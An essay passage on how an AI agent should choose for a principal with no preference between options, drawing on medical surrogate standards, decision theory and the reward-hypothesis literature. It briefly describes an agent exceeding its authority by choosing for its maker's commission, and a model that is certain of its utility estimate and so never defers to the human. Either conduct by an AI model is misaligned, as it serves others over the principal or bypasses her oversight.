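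Philosophers have no agreed names for these two ways of deciding. The closest match in wording comes from software engineering. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization*, a guide to controlling what programs may access, warns that an agent acting "on behalf of" a user is not acting "as" the user, and recommends giving it its own identity and limited permissions. The guide covers access to workspaces and documents, though, not whose values should settle a choice. A related question has come up in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, if Perplexity's view prevails, an agent that a person has explicitly authorised could count as an extension of her legal capacity. Even then, that status would establish only that the agent may act in her name, not which trip it should book.

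### Two standards from medicine

The ethical contrast is most developed in medicine, where a surrogate often has to decide for a patient who is unconscious or too confused to choose. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate decides for the patient by doing what would be good for them. Under the substituted judgement standard, the surrogate tries to decide as the patient, making the decision the patient would have made if competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* bases best interests on beneficence, the principle of doing good, and connects substituted judgement with respect for autonomy.

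*The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) adds "precedent autonomy", under which the surrogate carries out a decision the patient made while still competent, for instance in a living will. Most writers on the subject seem to treat best interests as a last resort, when nobody knows what the patient decided or would have decided.

Substituted judgement has a slightly disreputable past. In the nineteenth century, relatives of people whom the law called lunatics sometimes asked for a share of their surplus income. Courts could not give the money away freely, so they granted such requests on the ground that the owner would have done so if he had been of sound mind. As Broström recounts, some courts asked what this particular man would have done, but others asked what any reasonable person would have done, which made it easy to approve whatever seemed sensible. People who choose for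 someone else can still justify what they want themselves by claiming that the person would have wanted it.

Unlike these patients, an AI agent's principal is usually competent, so she can leave instructions, answer a message and complain afterwards. The agent needs a surrogate's standards only when it can't reach her or when she has asked it not to contact her.

### Where the standards agree and where they part

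Suppose the traveller had complete preferences about her own life, none based on factual mistakes, and the agent knew them all. Deciding as her would mean choosing whatever she ranked highest. Deciding for her would mean looking for what was best for her, and on many views the agent would choose the same option. Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, gives two reasons for thinking so. A person's desires and judgements may constitute what is good for her, or they may be the best evidence of it anyone has. Either way, an agent that satisfied her preferences would not need to distinguish between the two standards.

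Even when a person's preferences are complete, some people will think that serving him can differ from doing what he would do. Someone who believes smoking is bad for a contented smoker, whatever he prefers, will think so about his smoking. But an engineer who sets that dispute aside can treat "serve him" and "do what he would do" as one instruction.

When a person has a preferential gap, deciding for her and deciding as her become two separate instructions, and the agent can't fully carry out either. Her interests and her preferences both narrow the choice to Lisbon and Barcelona, but neither determines which of the two to choose.

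An agent that chose a city by the older, generic version of best interests, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as asking what a "reasonable" person would want, would be relying on someone else's values. This traveller's own values leave open how much thrift should count against architecture. If a reasonable tourist would save the money, the agent would send all its undecided clients to the cheaper city and tell each of them that it had acted in her interest.

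### What she "would have chosen"

Substituted judgement looks more promising, because the patient would presumably have reached some decision. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* notes that most objections to the standard are about how hard it is to know what a patient would have decided. Broström raises a different problem, which is that there may be nothing definite to know. A surrogate has to imagine the patient as competent, but the standard leaves open how competent, in what mood, with which beliefs and under what circumstances. The surrogate could imagine her as she was when last competent, at her most capable, as she characteristically was, or in some idealised condition, and each version of her might decide differently.

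The details that the standard leaves out rarely matter for a person with a firm preference. A lifelong vegetarian would refuse the steak in any situation. But the traveller's answer depends on those details. She would choose Lisbon on the evening after paying her rent, and Barcelona on a free Sunday with a book about Gaudí. An agent that imagines the Sunday will pick Barcelona because of the situation it chose to imagine.

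Sometimes the agent may know that the traveller always decides on her phone, in a hurry, and taps whichever option comes first. It can then forecast her choice quite reliably, but it is forecasting a pick. Thoma imagines a shopper who habitually takes the left of two identical lettuces. Handing this shopper the one on the right would not be disrespectful, and even the shopper has no good reason to stick to the habit. The traveller's tapping is much the same. An agent that copies it does no harm, but it can't claim to be following her values.

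If she would have thought hard and committed herself to one city, the forecast is about a commitment in Chang's sense, and Chang denies that predicting a commitment can replace making it.

The agent could consider what the principal actually values instead of what she would hypothetically choose. *Deciding for the Incompetent* compares the standard counterfactual account with accounts that rely on a patient's most recent desires and values, whether or not she still has them, and with accounts on which only her current ones matter. If the principal is competent and merely out of reach, her most recent values are normally her current ones, so the agent doesn't face the doctor's problem of choosing between them. But those values still don't settle which of the two cities to choose.

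### When a hypothetical choice carries weight

Even if there is a definite fact about what she would choose, acting on it may not let her govern her own life. Broström argues that the usual reasons for respecting a competent person's decisions do not carry over to decisions she never made. People who make their own choices develop their capacity to choose, often enjoy choosing, and become accountable for the result. None of this happens when somebody else works out what they would have done. Another familiar reason is that people are the best judges of their own interests. That reason hardly applies in a gap, where both options serve her interests and neither serves them better.

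Broström proposes that a substituted judgement expresses respect, because the surrogate takes the trouble to see the matter from the patient's point of view and doesn't treat their own outlook as special. This attitude is what matters morally, so a sincere guess does no harm merely by being wrong. The account is attractive for a daughter at a bedside but less helpful for a booking agent, because it is doubtful whether a program can have such an attitude at all.

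The philosopher Daniel Brudney argues that how much a hypothetical choice should count depends on the patient. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) describe his two main cases in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, an editorial on his article. One patient is a devout, longtime Jehovah's Witness. The other converted recently, isn't especially devout, and has belonged to several faiths before. Both would refuse a blood transfusion. The usual reading of substituted judgement gives both refusals equal weight, but Brudney thinks the first nearly settles what the doctors should do, while the second may count for rather little.

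He explains the difference by four "axes of authenticity": how well a patient's values fit together over time, how well they fit together at any one time, how far she has affirmed them on reflection, and how committed she has been to them. On this view, people care about what a patient would have chosen because living by her own values is part of what is good for her. She exercises no agency when a surrogate judges what she would have chosen.

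Brudney's point is a reason for an agent to discount some of its forecasts. If a client has praised trains for a month after watching a documentary, a prediction that she would take the train deserves less weight than the same prediction about someone who gave up flying fifteen years ago. However, his axes measure how far values are a person's own, not whether they settle the choice. A woman who has cared deeply about both music and her family's security for thirty years, and thought hard about each, might still have no preference between two particular jobs.

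### Authors and detectives

Atay Kozlovski, a philosopher at Zurich, argues that nobody should hand such choices to a machine. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (2023) describes a person choosing between music and accountancy, with only artistic pleasure and financial security at stake. Kozlovski applies the small improvement test with a $500 rise for the accountant and concludes, as Chang does, that the jobs are on a par and that the chooser has to commit to one kind of life. In ordinary decisions people look for the best answer, as detectives do, but in hard choices "we are not detectives but authors". An algorithm that picked a job would be easy to build, but he thinks anyone who relied on it would become a marionette and give up the power to shape who they are.

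The argument has some force. The usual case for delegating to a better-informed expert fails here because there is no right answer for the machine to find, however much data it has about the person. If Chang's theory of commitment is correct, the person can also make a commitment that no one else can make for her.

But Kozlovski's criterion for which choices people should keep is far too broad. He relies on the structure of the choice and rejects stakes as the criterion, because people already let machines trade stocks and drive cars. Yet two sandwiches can pass the small improvement test as easily as two careers, and it is hard to believe that someone who lets an app order her lunch has given up part of her identity. The criterion must also include stakes, measured by how much the choice shapes a life and not by how much money is involved. A large stock trade may then matter less than a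 modest change of job, which is probably what Kozlovski meant.

The comparison with authors also allows for more help than he suggests. Broström discusses what ethicists call the "continuer view", on which a patient's life has the structure of a story, and a surrogate should finish it in a way that coheres with what the patient has already written. If that view makes sense, someone else can sometimes write a passage that belongs in her story. But when she has a gap, the surrogate can't rely on coherence alone, because a life with the orchestra and a life with the accounting firm would both fit the earlier chapters.

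A stronger reply is that delegation can itself be an exercise of will. A mother who lets an agent plan her holidays so that she can spend her evenings with her children has made a choice about what matters to her. She is not a marionette if she made that choice herself and can reverse it. If the agent picks Lisbon, she has committed herself only to a life in which she doesn't deliberate about where to go, and that may reveal more about her than the choice of city would.

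How far such delegation should extend depends partly on competence. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that a principal would prefer to have an agent handle every possible decision only if she regards its values as almost perfectly aligned with hers. If she delegates only some kinds of decision, considerable misalignment may be tolerable, because the agent knows more or has options that she lacks. Their principal always maximises expected utility, so she never has a preferential gap, and the model does not count losing the chance to commit as a loss. It still supports a sensible division in which she delegates decisions about travel but makes career decisions herself.

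### Permission given in advance

She can also authorise the agent beforehand to choose in her place. In *Vesting Agent-Relative Permissions in a Proxy* (2018), the philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward argues that you can vest your moral permission to give your own life extra weight in a proxy, who may then do on your behalf what would otherwise be wrong for her to do. If you are drowning along with two strangers, and could save either yourself or both of them, that permission allows you to save yourself. A bystander choosing between you and the strangers would not normally have it.

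The traveller's case is much milder, since no lives are at stake. But she too has a freedom that an outsider lacks. She may take either trip without explaining herself to anyone, whereas an agent that spends her money ordinarily owes her a reason. If she gives this freedom to the agent, it no longer has to show that Lisbon was better than Barcelona, only that both were eligible and that the choice was within what she authorised.

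Without such an authorisation, it is risky to treat the agent's choice as if it were hers. *Surrogate Decision Making*, a chapter in a volume on moral capacity, challenges the presumption that surrogate decisions should be regarded just like patients' own. A patient may take risks with her own health that would be alarming if a surrogate took them for her. Authorising the agent narrows that difference, but it doesn't give her a reason to prefer what the agent picks. After the booking, the traveller has no complaint, but she is no more attached to Lisbon than she was before. An advance authorisation therefore works well for holidays, where few people mind the lack of attachment, and less well for jobs or marriages. It also covers only choices made on her behalf, so an agent exceeds it by choosing a hotel because the hotel pays the agent's maker a commission, even if the hotel is good.

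### Whose attitude to risk?

A similar problem arises when the agent knows how good every outcome would be for its principal, but not how much risk she would accept. Thoma gives the example of a patient with two possible treatments. One is certain to shorten her life by two years. The other has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by eighteen years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all, for an average loss of 1.8 years. Many decision theorists now think that a rational person who values every year equally may choose either. What should someone choosing for her do?

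Thoma distinguishes three views on which attitude to risk we should apply when choosing for someone else. We may be free to apply any reasonable attitude, including our own; we may all have to apply the same one, such as neutrality or caution; or we may have to defer to the other person's attitude where we know it. Intuitions don't settle which view is right. Lara Buchak finds it obvious that we should defer, whereas Luc Bovens thinks it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than those people would choose for themselves.

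Thoma thinks the answer depends on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose a cautious patient would have taken the certain loss, but the doctor chose the gamble and all went well. If the patient cares about safety for its own sake, she still missed out on something, because the doctor exposed her to a danger that she minded. The ordinary reasons for deferring to people's values then apply to her caution as well. If caution is only her way of pursuing long life, she got everything she wanted, even though she would have chosen differently. The case for deference is then much weaker, perhaps as weak as the case for copying the habit with the lettuces. Murray and Buchak suggest an intermediate view, that attitudes to risk resemble plans or resolutions. Thoma points out that, even so, a cautious person may be happy for someone who acts on her behalf to take more risks.

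This distinction is also useful beyond risk. Whenever a principal tends to break ties in a certain way, the agent can ask whether she values choosing that way or is just used to it. The agent should respect her choice if she always takes the train because she likes arriving slowly, but it need not follow her habit of taking the first flight on the list.

Thoma mentions an account by Nebel and Buchak on which, if reasonable attitudes to risk rank two gambles differently, it is indeterminate which gamble is better for a person, whatever her own attitude. This is close to Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of incommensurability, with attitudes to risk in place of permissible rankings. If Nebel and Buchak are right, the person's interests don't settle whether the agent should gamble, and only respect for her own way of choosing could.

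### The user or the designer

So far the agent has stood in for the traveller, but in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whether that is always so. An artificial agent that bears no responsibility of its own acts as a "moral proxy" for some person. That person could be whoever would otherwise have made the choice, such as its user, or someone who controls many agents at once, such as a designer or regulator. Thoma calls the question of which it should be the "moral proxy problem".

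The answer changes what the agent should do. In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many human coordinators, who might face such a choice once in a career, would save the one, and this seems neither irrational nor immoral. A designer, however, decides how the program will handle every such case, and from that position the cautious policy looks indefensible. Over a hundred independent cases, it saves a hundred people, while the other policy saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than a hundred.

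Both answers have drawbacks. If agents stand in for their users, more people will almost certainly die overall, because each agent respects a reasonable reluctance to gamble. If they stand in for designers, they will make choices that people would reject on reflection in the individual case, and companies or governments will control decisions that many people used to make separately. Thoma also thinks it unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that makes sense only from the designer's position. Individual control has the advantage of leaving contested questions to the people they concern.

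Sometimes the two positions agree. Each driver may prefer that all cars follow one considerate programme, since everybody would be worse off if each driver chose a selfish one. The rescue case is different because each rescue is independent of the others.

The designer's best argument depends on a common measure. In the rescue centre, three lives are more than one, so over many cases one policy saves more lives. If a thousand travellers each have a gap between Lisbon and Barcelona, however, sending them all to Lisbon produces no such surplus, because neither trip is better for any of them. Large numbers of identical picks may have other effects, on hotel prices for instance, and those could give a designer or a regulator a reason to step in. But overriding what each traveller has said about how to choose would not make the travellers themselves better off.

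### Two job offers

We can test both standards on Kozlovski's example of the musician and the accountant. A woman trained in both professions has authorised an agent to handle her job applications and accept an offer, without saying which one to accept. She then goes on a trek with no phone signal until Monday. On Wednesday an orchestra and an accounting firm each offer her a job, and both offers expire on Friday. She has told the agent that having neither job would be worse than having either.

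The agent should first try to return the decision to her. It can ask both employers for an extension until Monday and write to any emergency contacts she has named. If that fails, it has to decide.

If the agent goes by her interests, it should accept one of the jobs, because letting both offers lapse is the only outcome it knows to be worse. It should also check for anything that breaks the apparent tie, such as a clause in the firm's contract that forbids outside performances. If it finds nothing, and a slightly higher salary at the firm would not decide the matter either, the best-interests standard gives no further guidance. Choosing the steady income because a generic "reasonable person" might prefer it would decide for her how much security should count against music, which is the question she has left open.

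Substituted judgement requires the agent to look at the person's own history. If she once wrote that she would take any orchestra that would have her, and never changed her mind, there was no gap after all and the agent should choose the orchestra for her. Brudney's axes help the agent judge how seriously to take such a message. A resolution she has kept for ten years counts for much more than a remark after a good concert. If the agent finds only that people with her record choose the orchestra about 70 per cent of the time, that doesn't show that she prefers the orchestra or that it would be better for her.

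The forecast still has a practical use. If it applies to what she will want on Monday, accepting the orchestra leaves a 30 per cent chance that she will want to undo the choice, and accepting the firm leaves a 70 per cent chance. The agent should also consider how much trouble each acceptance would be to undo. Accepting the firm becomes safer if the orchestra's contract is more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as much trouble to undo as the firm's. This comparison doesn't rank the two careers, because it covers only the trouble of correcting a mistake, which is much easier to put on one scale.

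Whether accepting one job is reversible depends on whether the other job will still be there when she comes home. The firm may let new staff leave at a week's notice, but if the orchestra gives her seat to another player on Saturday, all she can do on Monday is resign and have no job. If the orchestra will keep her seat until Tuesday whatever she signs elsewhere, the agent should accept the firm's offer, even if it forecasts that she will choose the orchestra, because she will come home to the same choice she would have faced on Wednesday. The agent should also be fair to the employers. If it accepts an offer while expecting her to reconsider, it should tell them that she has not yet confirmed, and not present the acceptance as settled.

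If no option can be reversed, the agent may pick one, even by tossing a coin. Chang objects to tossing coins, but her objection leaves room for doing so when both jobs would disappear after a deadline. The cellist's authorisation covers the pick, though it does not make the result a commitment of hers. If the orchestra post also began with a risky trial year and the agent didn't know her attitude to risk, Buchak would have it apply the most cautious reasonable attitude, on the ground that no reasonable person could fault it for excessive caution. But the cellist might well fault it if she came home to find that its caution had lost her the orchestra post, and Thoma remarks that Buchak does not explain why only a daring chooser is open to blame.

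Broström mentions a standard under which a surrogate makes the decision that the patient will later ratify. This standard gives the agent no guidance here, because the woman might well come to approve of either job. After a year in the orchestra she may be unable to imagine life as an accountant, and the reverse may be true after a year at the firm.

On Monday the agent should tell her that both offers were acceptable, that it found no preference of hers between them, and what it tried before deciding. It should also tell her what settled the matter, whether that was the orchestra's willingness to wait, a forecast or a coin, and what she can still change and by when. It should not tell her that the orchestra suited her better, or that she would have chosen it. If she believed that, she might feel bound by a preference that nobody had found, and let Tuesday's deadline pass without asking what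 she wanted. The agent should also record the acceptance as a pick, and not as evidence that she prefers music to money. Otherwise its next choice on her behalf will rest on a preference that it invented.

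## Formal theory: what an optimising agent can represent

Many AI agents have no way to record that the cellist lacked a preference between the two jobs because, as Goodman explained, they reduce every option to a single number. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet to be represented this way, and preferential gaps violate those conditions.

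### What a single number implies

Decision theorists write A ≽ B when a person likes A at least as much as B. She prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent if both hold. If neither holds, she has a preferential gap. The two basic axioms are:

- Completeness: for any options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A utility function u gives each option a real number. It represents the traveller's preferences if A ≽ B holds exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). For any two real numbers, at least one is as large as the other, so preferences represented this way must be complete. They must also be transitive, because ≥ is transitive. The same requirements apply with a reward function if the agent adds up the rewards and compares the totals. This holds however sophisticated the function is. A neural network may take account of the traveller's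 budget, taste in buildings and mood that week, but if it outputs one number per trip, any two trips will be either ranked or tied.

### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each step, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that maximising the expected sum of these rewards captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". If Sutton is right, either the traveller's gap is not part of her goals or it does not exist.

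*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, proved that some tasks are beyond any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the agent's most recent step. A year later Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, claimed to have disproved the hypothesis outright. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked instead what goals would have to be like for it to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of what an agent observes and does, and over lotteries between histories. They proved that a Markov reward captures such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Besides completeness and transitivity, these are:

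- Independence: if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a lottery with A as a prize to the same lottery with B in its place.
- Continuity: if you rank B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to you as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them, by a factor γ that depends on the step, but cannot enlarge or reverse it.

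The first four axioms, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s, are enough to guarantee a utility function whose expected value matches the person's preferences. The fifth lets a designer split that utility into rewards for single steps.

The hypothesis therefore fails for anyone whose preferences are incomplete. Bowling and colleagues recognise that having no preference differs from indifference, and mention that Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. They do not argue that a rational person must have complete preferences, so their theorem leaves open whether the traveller is making a mistake. It implies only that no reward function can represent her preferences as they are. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concludes that rewards can encode only goals without incomparability or incommensurability. The survey *Reinforcement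 Learning* (2024) treats the truth of the hypothesis as depending on what "goals and purposes" means.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, the later version of their paper, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an agent with several rewards and a rule that uses them to rank every policy, meaning every complete plan for what to do in each situation. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot reproduce the rule "take the cheaper trip, and let architecture break ties". That rule ranks every pair of plans, so one reward may be unable to represent even a complete ranking. Because the proof assumes completeness, it does not cover rankings with gaps, which leave some pairs of plans unranked.

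Bowling and colleagues trace some of these failures to other axioms. Suppose the traveller wants the most beautiful trips she can get while spending at most 500 euros on average. She prefers a decent trip for 500 euros to a splendid one for 700, which exceeds the budget. Now suppose she chooses between two lotteries, each a coin toss between one of these trips and a modest trip for 300 euros. Both lotteries keep her average spending within budget, so she prefers the one with the splendid trip. This violates independence, even though she had a preference in both choices.

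Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent with the two job offers followed such an instruction when it tried to keep the cellist's choice open. For any one environment, some reward function expresses the instruction, but except in trivial cases no single reward function expresses it in every environment. The designer would therefore need to know details of the agent's environment in advance, such as which employers hold a place open until Tuesday.

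### Scoring the two cities

Suppose the booking agent scores each trip from 0 to 10 for cost and for architecture. The cheapest trips score 10 for cost, and a difference of half a point represents twenty euros. The agent then combines the scores by scalarisation. It multiplies the cost score by a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies the architecture score by 1 minus that weight, and adds the results.

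| Trip | Cost | Architecture | Total, cost weight 0.4 | Total, cost weight 0.5 | Total, cost weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Barcelona | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Lisbon, 20 euros off | 8.5 | 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 | 7.1 |
| Lisbon, much improved | 10 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 8.25 | 8.6 |
| Venice | 0 | 8.1 | 4.86 | 4.05 | 3.24 |

With equal weights, Lisbon and Barcelona tie at 6.5. The discount raises Lisbon's score to 6.75, so the agent books it, contrary to the traveller's judgement in the small improvement test. Unequal weights would not help, because they put one city ahead even before the discount.

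Now suppose that her values permit cost weights of both 0.4 and 0.6, in the way Hájek and Rabinowicz describe. Barcelona leads by 6.8 to 6.2 at 0.4, and Lisbon leads by the same margin at 0.6. After the discount, Barcelona still leads at 0.4, by 6.8 to 6.4, and Lisbon leads at 0.6, by 7.1 to 6.2. The two weightings rank the cities differently both before and after the discount, which fits her judgements, and both rank the discounted Lisbon trip above the full-price one. If the Lisbon trip became eighty euros cheaper and included visits to some fine buildings, it would beat Barcelona on both weightings and the agent could book it.

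If one trip has a higher total than another at weights of both 0.4 and 0.6, it also has a higher total at every weight in between, because the difference between their totals is linear in the weight.

The agent now counts A ≽ B as true only if A scores at least as high as B on every permitted weighting. This relation is still transitive because the ranking on each weighting is transitive. It is no longer complete, because neither city scores at least as high as the other on both weightings.

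### Trade-offs that are not hard

Many programs that pursue several objectives look for Pareto-optimal options, but such an option can be easy to reject. The Venice trip costs 320 euros more than Lisbon and has slightly finer architecture than Barcelona. It is Pareto-optimal because neither city is at least as good on both cost and architecture. Yet it ranks far behind under both permitted weightings. It would come first only if cost had a weight below about 2 per cent, and the traveller would reject it without hesitation.

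The two ideas are closely related, though. One trip beats another on every weighting between 0 and 1 exactly when it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. An agent that permits all these weightings, including those of a client who hardly cares about price, therefore ends up with Pareto-optimality.

Pareto-optimality also does not distinguish gaps from ties. Wang compares a bundle of three apples and four oranges with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. A shopper might be indifferent between them or might have a gap. Both bundles are Pareto-optimal in either case, because switching from one to the other always means giving up some apples or some oranges.

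### Wang's identification argument

Wang concludes that current AI agents cannot identify hard choices, because they are built to optimise. An agent with several objectives can scalarise, combining them into a single score, but this presupposes completeness, meaning that for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. The agent can instead list the Pareto-optimal options, but this list doesn't distinguish hard choices from ties and easy trade-offs, and no later step in the optimisation separates them. Training a language model to balance accuracy against other goals doesn't solve the problem, in Wang's view, because the developers make that trade-off during training, with a scalar reward.

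An agent's hesitation is not reliable evidence of a gap. Engineers measure hesitation by entropy, which is high when an agent spreads its probabilities evenly over the options, but Wang points out that equality and missing information also produce an even spread. A standard model of choice, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes and criticises, can produce hesitation from scores that contain no gap. In this model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its expected utility, where β measures how reliably the chooser takes the better option. With β at 1 and the equal-weight scores, the chooser takes each city half the time, and after the discount it still takes Lisbon only about 56 per cent of the time.

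Wang's argument holds for an agent's objective but not for its beliefs. An agent can maximise a single number and still believe that its principal has no preference between two trips. The agent ranks its own actions, which include asking her as well as booking either city. If its designer rewarded asking whenever the agent believed there was a gap in her preferences, the agent's ranking would be complete, with asking at the top. Skalse and Abate note that if a designer wants only one particular behaviour, and that behaviour is a fixed rule for what to do in each state, some reward function makes it optimal.

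The agent still needs a way to arrive at the belief. If it models the traveller with a single utility function, the model can represent preferences and ties but not gaps, so the agent will never have a reason to ask. The completeness problem therefore lies mainly in the agent's model of its principal.

### A jury of reward models

Wang's proposed solution uses several reward models and marks a choice as hard when they conflict. The agent treats one trip as preferred only if every model scores it higher, and two trips as equal only if every model scores them the same. With two objectives and at least two different weightings, two trips can be equal only if their scores match on each objective. The agent would treat two seats in the same row as equal, but never a cheap trip and a beautiful one. That seems acceptable, since the small improvement test usually rules out ties between such different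 trips anyway.

The unanimity rule is essential, because most ensembles (groups of models) take a vote instead. If a hundred models have cost weights spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, they split evenly over the original trips, but about 69 of them rank Lisbon higher once it is twenty euros cheaper. A majority vote would then book Lisbon, and the agent would again fail to represent the gap.

Unanimity rules are older than Wang's proposal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes choice rules that return a set of acceptable options instead of a single option. Two such rules are maximality, which keeps every option that no other option dominates, and E-admissibility, which keeps every option that comes first on at least one utility function. If the utilities are the totals at 0.4 and 0.6, both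 rules discard full-price Lisbon once the discount is available, and both keep discounted Lisbon and Barcelona.

Maximality and E-admissibility give different results for compromthe options that are compromises. A trip to Valencia that scores 6.2 for cost and 6.7 for architecture totals 6.5 when cost has a weight of 0.4 and 6.4 when it has a weight of 0.6. Barcelona beats it only at 0.4 and discounted Lisbon only at 0.6, so maximality keeps Valencia. E-admissibility discards it because it never comes first at any permitted weight. An agent that has to justify its bookings should discard it too, because no permitted weighting of cost and architecture would have led it to choose Valencia.

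*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists further tools for incomplete preferences, including utilities that are vectors or intervals and CP-nets, which store conditional preferences such as "if we go in summer, I'd rather be by the sea". Programs can also learn incomplete preferences from examples. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a chooser with two hidden utilities who kept both options whenever the utilities conflicted. From 100 choices among 60 options, a program recovered both utilities, apart from differences that would not affect any choice. Sixty options make 1,770 pairs, so the program did not need a record of every pair, which Laitinen and Sahlgren feared would be necessary. However, the task was easy because each option was a point on a line and the program knew which rule the chooser followed.

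Wang's claim that all current agents lack this ability is best read as a claim about what companies build, because the mathematics has been available for some time. Wang's contribution is to treat disagreement among the models as a fact about the choice, whereas an engineer would normally average it away as noise.

### Where the weights come from

The result now depends on the permitted range of weights, and a range such as 0.4 to 0.6 is less neutral than it sounds. Suppose an engineer scores architecture out of 100, so that Lisbon gets 50 and Barcelona 80, and keeps the same range of weights. Barcelona's total is now higher than Lisbon's at both ends of the range, by 50 to 33.2 at a cost weight of 0.4 and by 35 to 24.8 at 0.6. The gap has disappeared, although neither the trips nor the traveller's values have changed.

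A safer method is to ask her at what prices she would switch. Say she would take Lisbon if it were at least sixty euros cheaper, and Barcelona if Lisbon cost at least forty euros more. Sixty euros off raises Lisbon's cost score to 9.5, which ties it with Barcelona at a weight of 0.4. Forty euros more lowers the score to 7, which ties them at 0.6. Her answers set the two weights, and if the engineer changed the scale, the same answers would give correspondingly different weights. She therefore chooses the range, which seems right for her own holiday. For hiring or organ allocation, one person's switching points would not be enough, and the people responsible for the policy would have to agree on a range and defend it.

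Her answers also make the edges of the gap implausibly sharp. With 59 euros off, the agent treats the choice as hard, but with 61 euros off it books Lisbon without asking her. If the lower weight were 0.39 instead of 0.4, the switch would come at almost 68 euros. Nobody's values are that exact, so the example illustrates Broome's complaint about sharp boundaries. Replacing each edge with a range wouldn't solve the problem, because the range would have sharp edges too.

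The agent can soften the effect by looking at how many models agree. In the ensemble of a hundred, about 69 favour Lisbon at twenty euros off and about 86 at forty. The agent might ask the traveller when the models split fairly evenly, and book with a short explanation when nearly all agree. The cut-off would still be arbitrary, but if it were slightly wrong, the traveller would only face an unnecessary question or be booked on a trip that most sensible weightings favour.

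### A gap or an unknown weight

The same two weights could instead represent the agent's uncertainty, if the traveller has one true weight and the agent thinks 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely. The expected totals are then 6.5 for Lisbon, 6.5 for Barcelona and 6.75 for discounted Lisbon, so the agent should book the discounted trip if it can't ask her. Asking would raise the expected total to 6.95, because the agent would book Barcelona if the weight is 0.4 and discounted Lisbon if it is 0.6. If the two weights represent a gap, she has no true weight to report.

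Wang contrasts the ensemble with robust optimisation, a family of methods for an agent that does not know the correct weights. A common version chooses the option with the best worst case. The worst cases here are 6.2 for each of the original trips and 6.4 for discounted Lisbon, so a small discount also settles the choice under this method. Wang adds that robust optimisation uses a continuous range of weights, while the ensemble uses a set of precise ones. With two objectives this difference hardly matters, because checking the two ends of the range is enough. The important difference is whether a correct weight exists, which the agent cannot tell from the scores.

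More evidence may help the agent tell whether the traveller has one true weight or a gap. If she has one true weight, the range of weights that fits her choices should narrow as the agent sees more of them. If she has a gap, the range should persist. But a range can also persist because her choices were uninformative, and forced choices are especially likely to mislead. Benavoli and colleagues insist that uncertain learning and incomplete preferences are "two separate issues", and their program handles both. It assigns probabilities to *pairs* of utilities, so it can represent uncertainty about each utility while still treating the conflict between them as real. An agent built this way could think it 70 per cent likely that the traveller has a gap and 30 per cent likely that she has a firm preference it hasn't discovered.

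She might also just fail to notice small differences. Benavoli and colleagues describe a chooser with one utility function who can tell two options apart only if their utilities differ by more than a fixed threshold. This chooser can show the same pattern as someone with a gap. Suppose her threshold is 0.5 and her utilities are 6.3 for Lisbon, 6.5 for Barcelona and 6.9 for discounted Lisbon. She notices that the discount improves Lisbon but cannot tell either Lisbon trip from Barcelona.

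A second discount can reveal the difference. If she notices each of two successive improvements to Lisbon, the best and worst versions differ by more than two thresholds, so Barcelona cannot be within one threshold of both. If she still has no preference between Barcelona and any of the three Lisbon trips, a single utility with a fixed threshold cannot explain her answers. The scores in the table predict this pattern for discounts of twenty and forty euros, and the agent could check for it by asking her a few questions. The test excludes only this simplest version of the theory. A sceptic can reply that the threshold is not fixed, because people are worse at comparing a price with a building than at comparing two prices.

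### An assistant that compares vectors

In an assistance game, a program tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what it is, and learns about it from her choices. In the version that Benavoli and colleagues take from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-workers, the program can carry out a new option, keep the status quo or defer to her, in which case she allows or blocks the new option.

Suppose the booking agent is considering a change to a reservation, and assigns equal probability to the change gaining the traveller 3 units of utility and losing her 2. If it makes the change without asking, the expected gain is 0.5. If it asks, and she never errs, she will allow the change only if it benefits her, so the expected gain is 1.5. An uncertain agent therefore does best to defer to her. But if an agent's model treats her utility as certain and assumes she sometimes errs, it will calculate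 that asking can only lower the expected gain. In 1,000 simulated games, a program that used a single best estimate of the person's utility never calculated that deferring was best.

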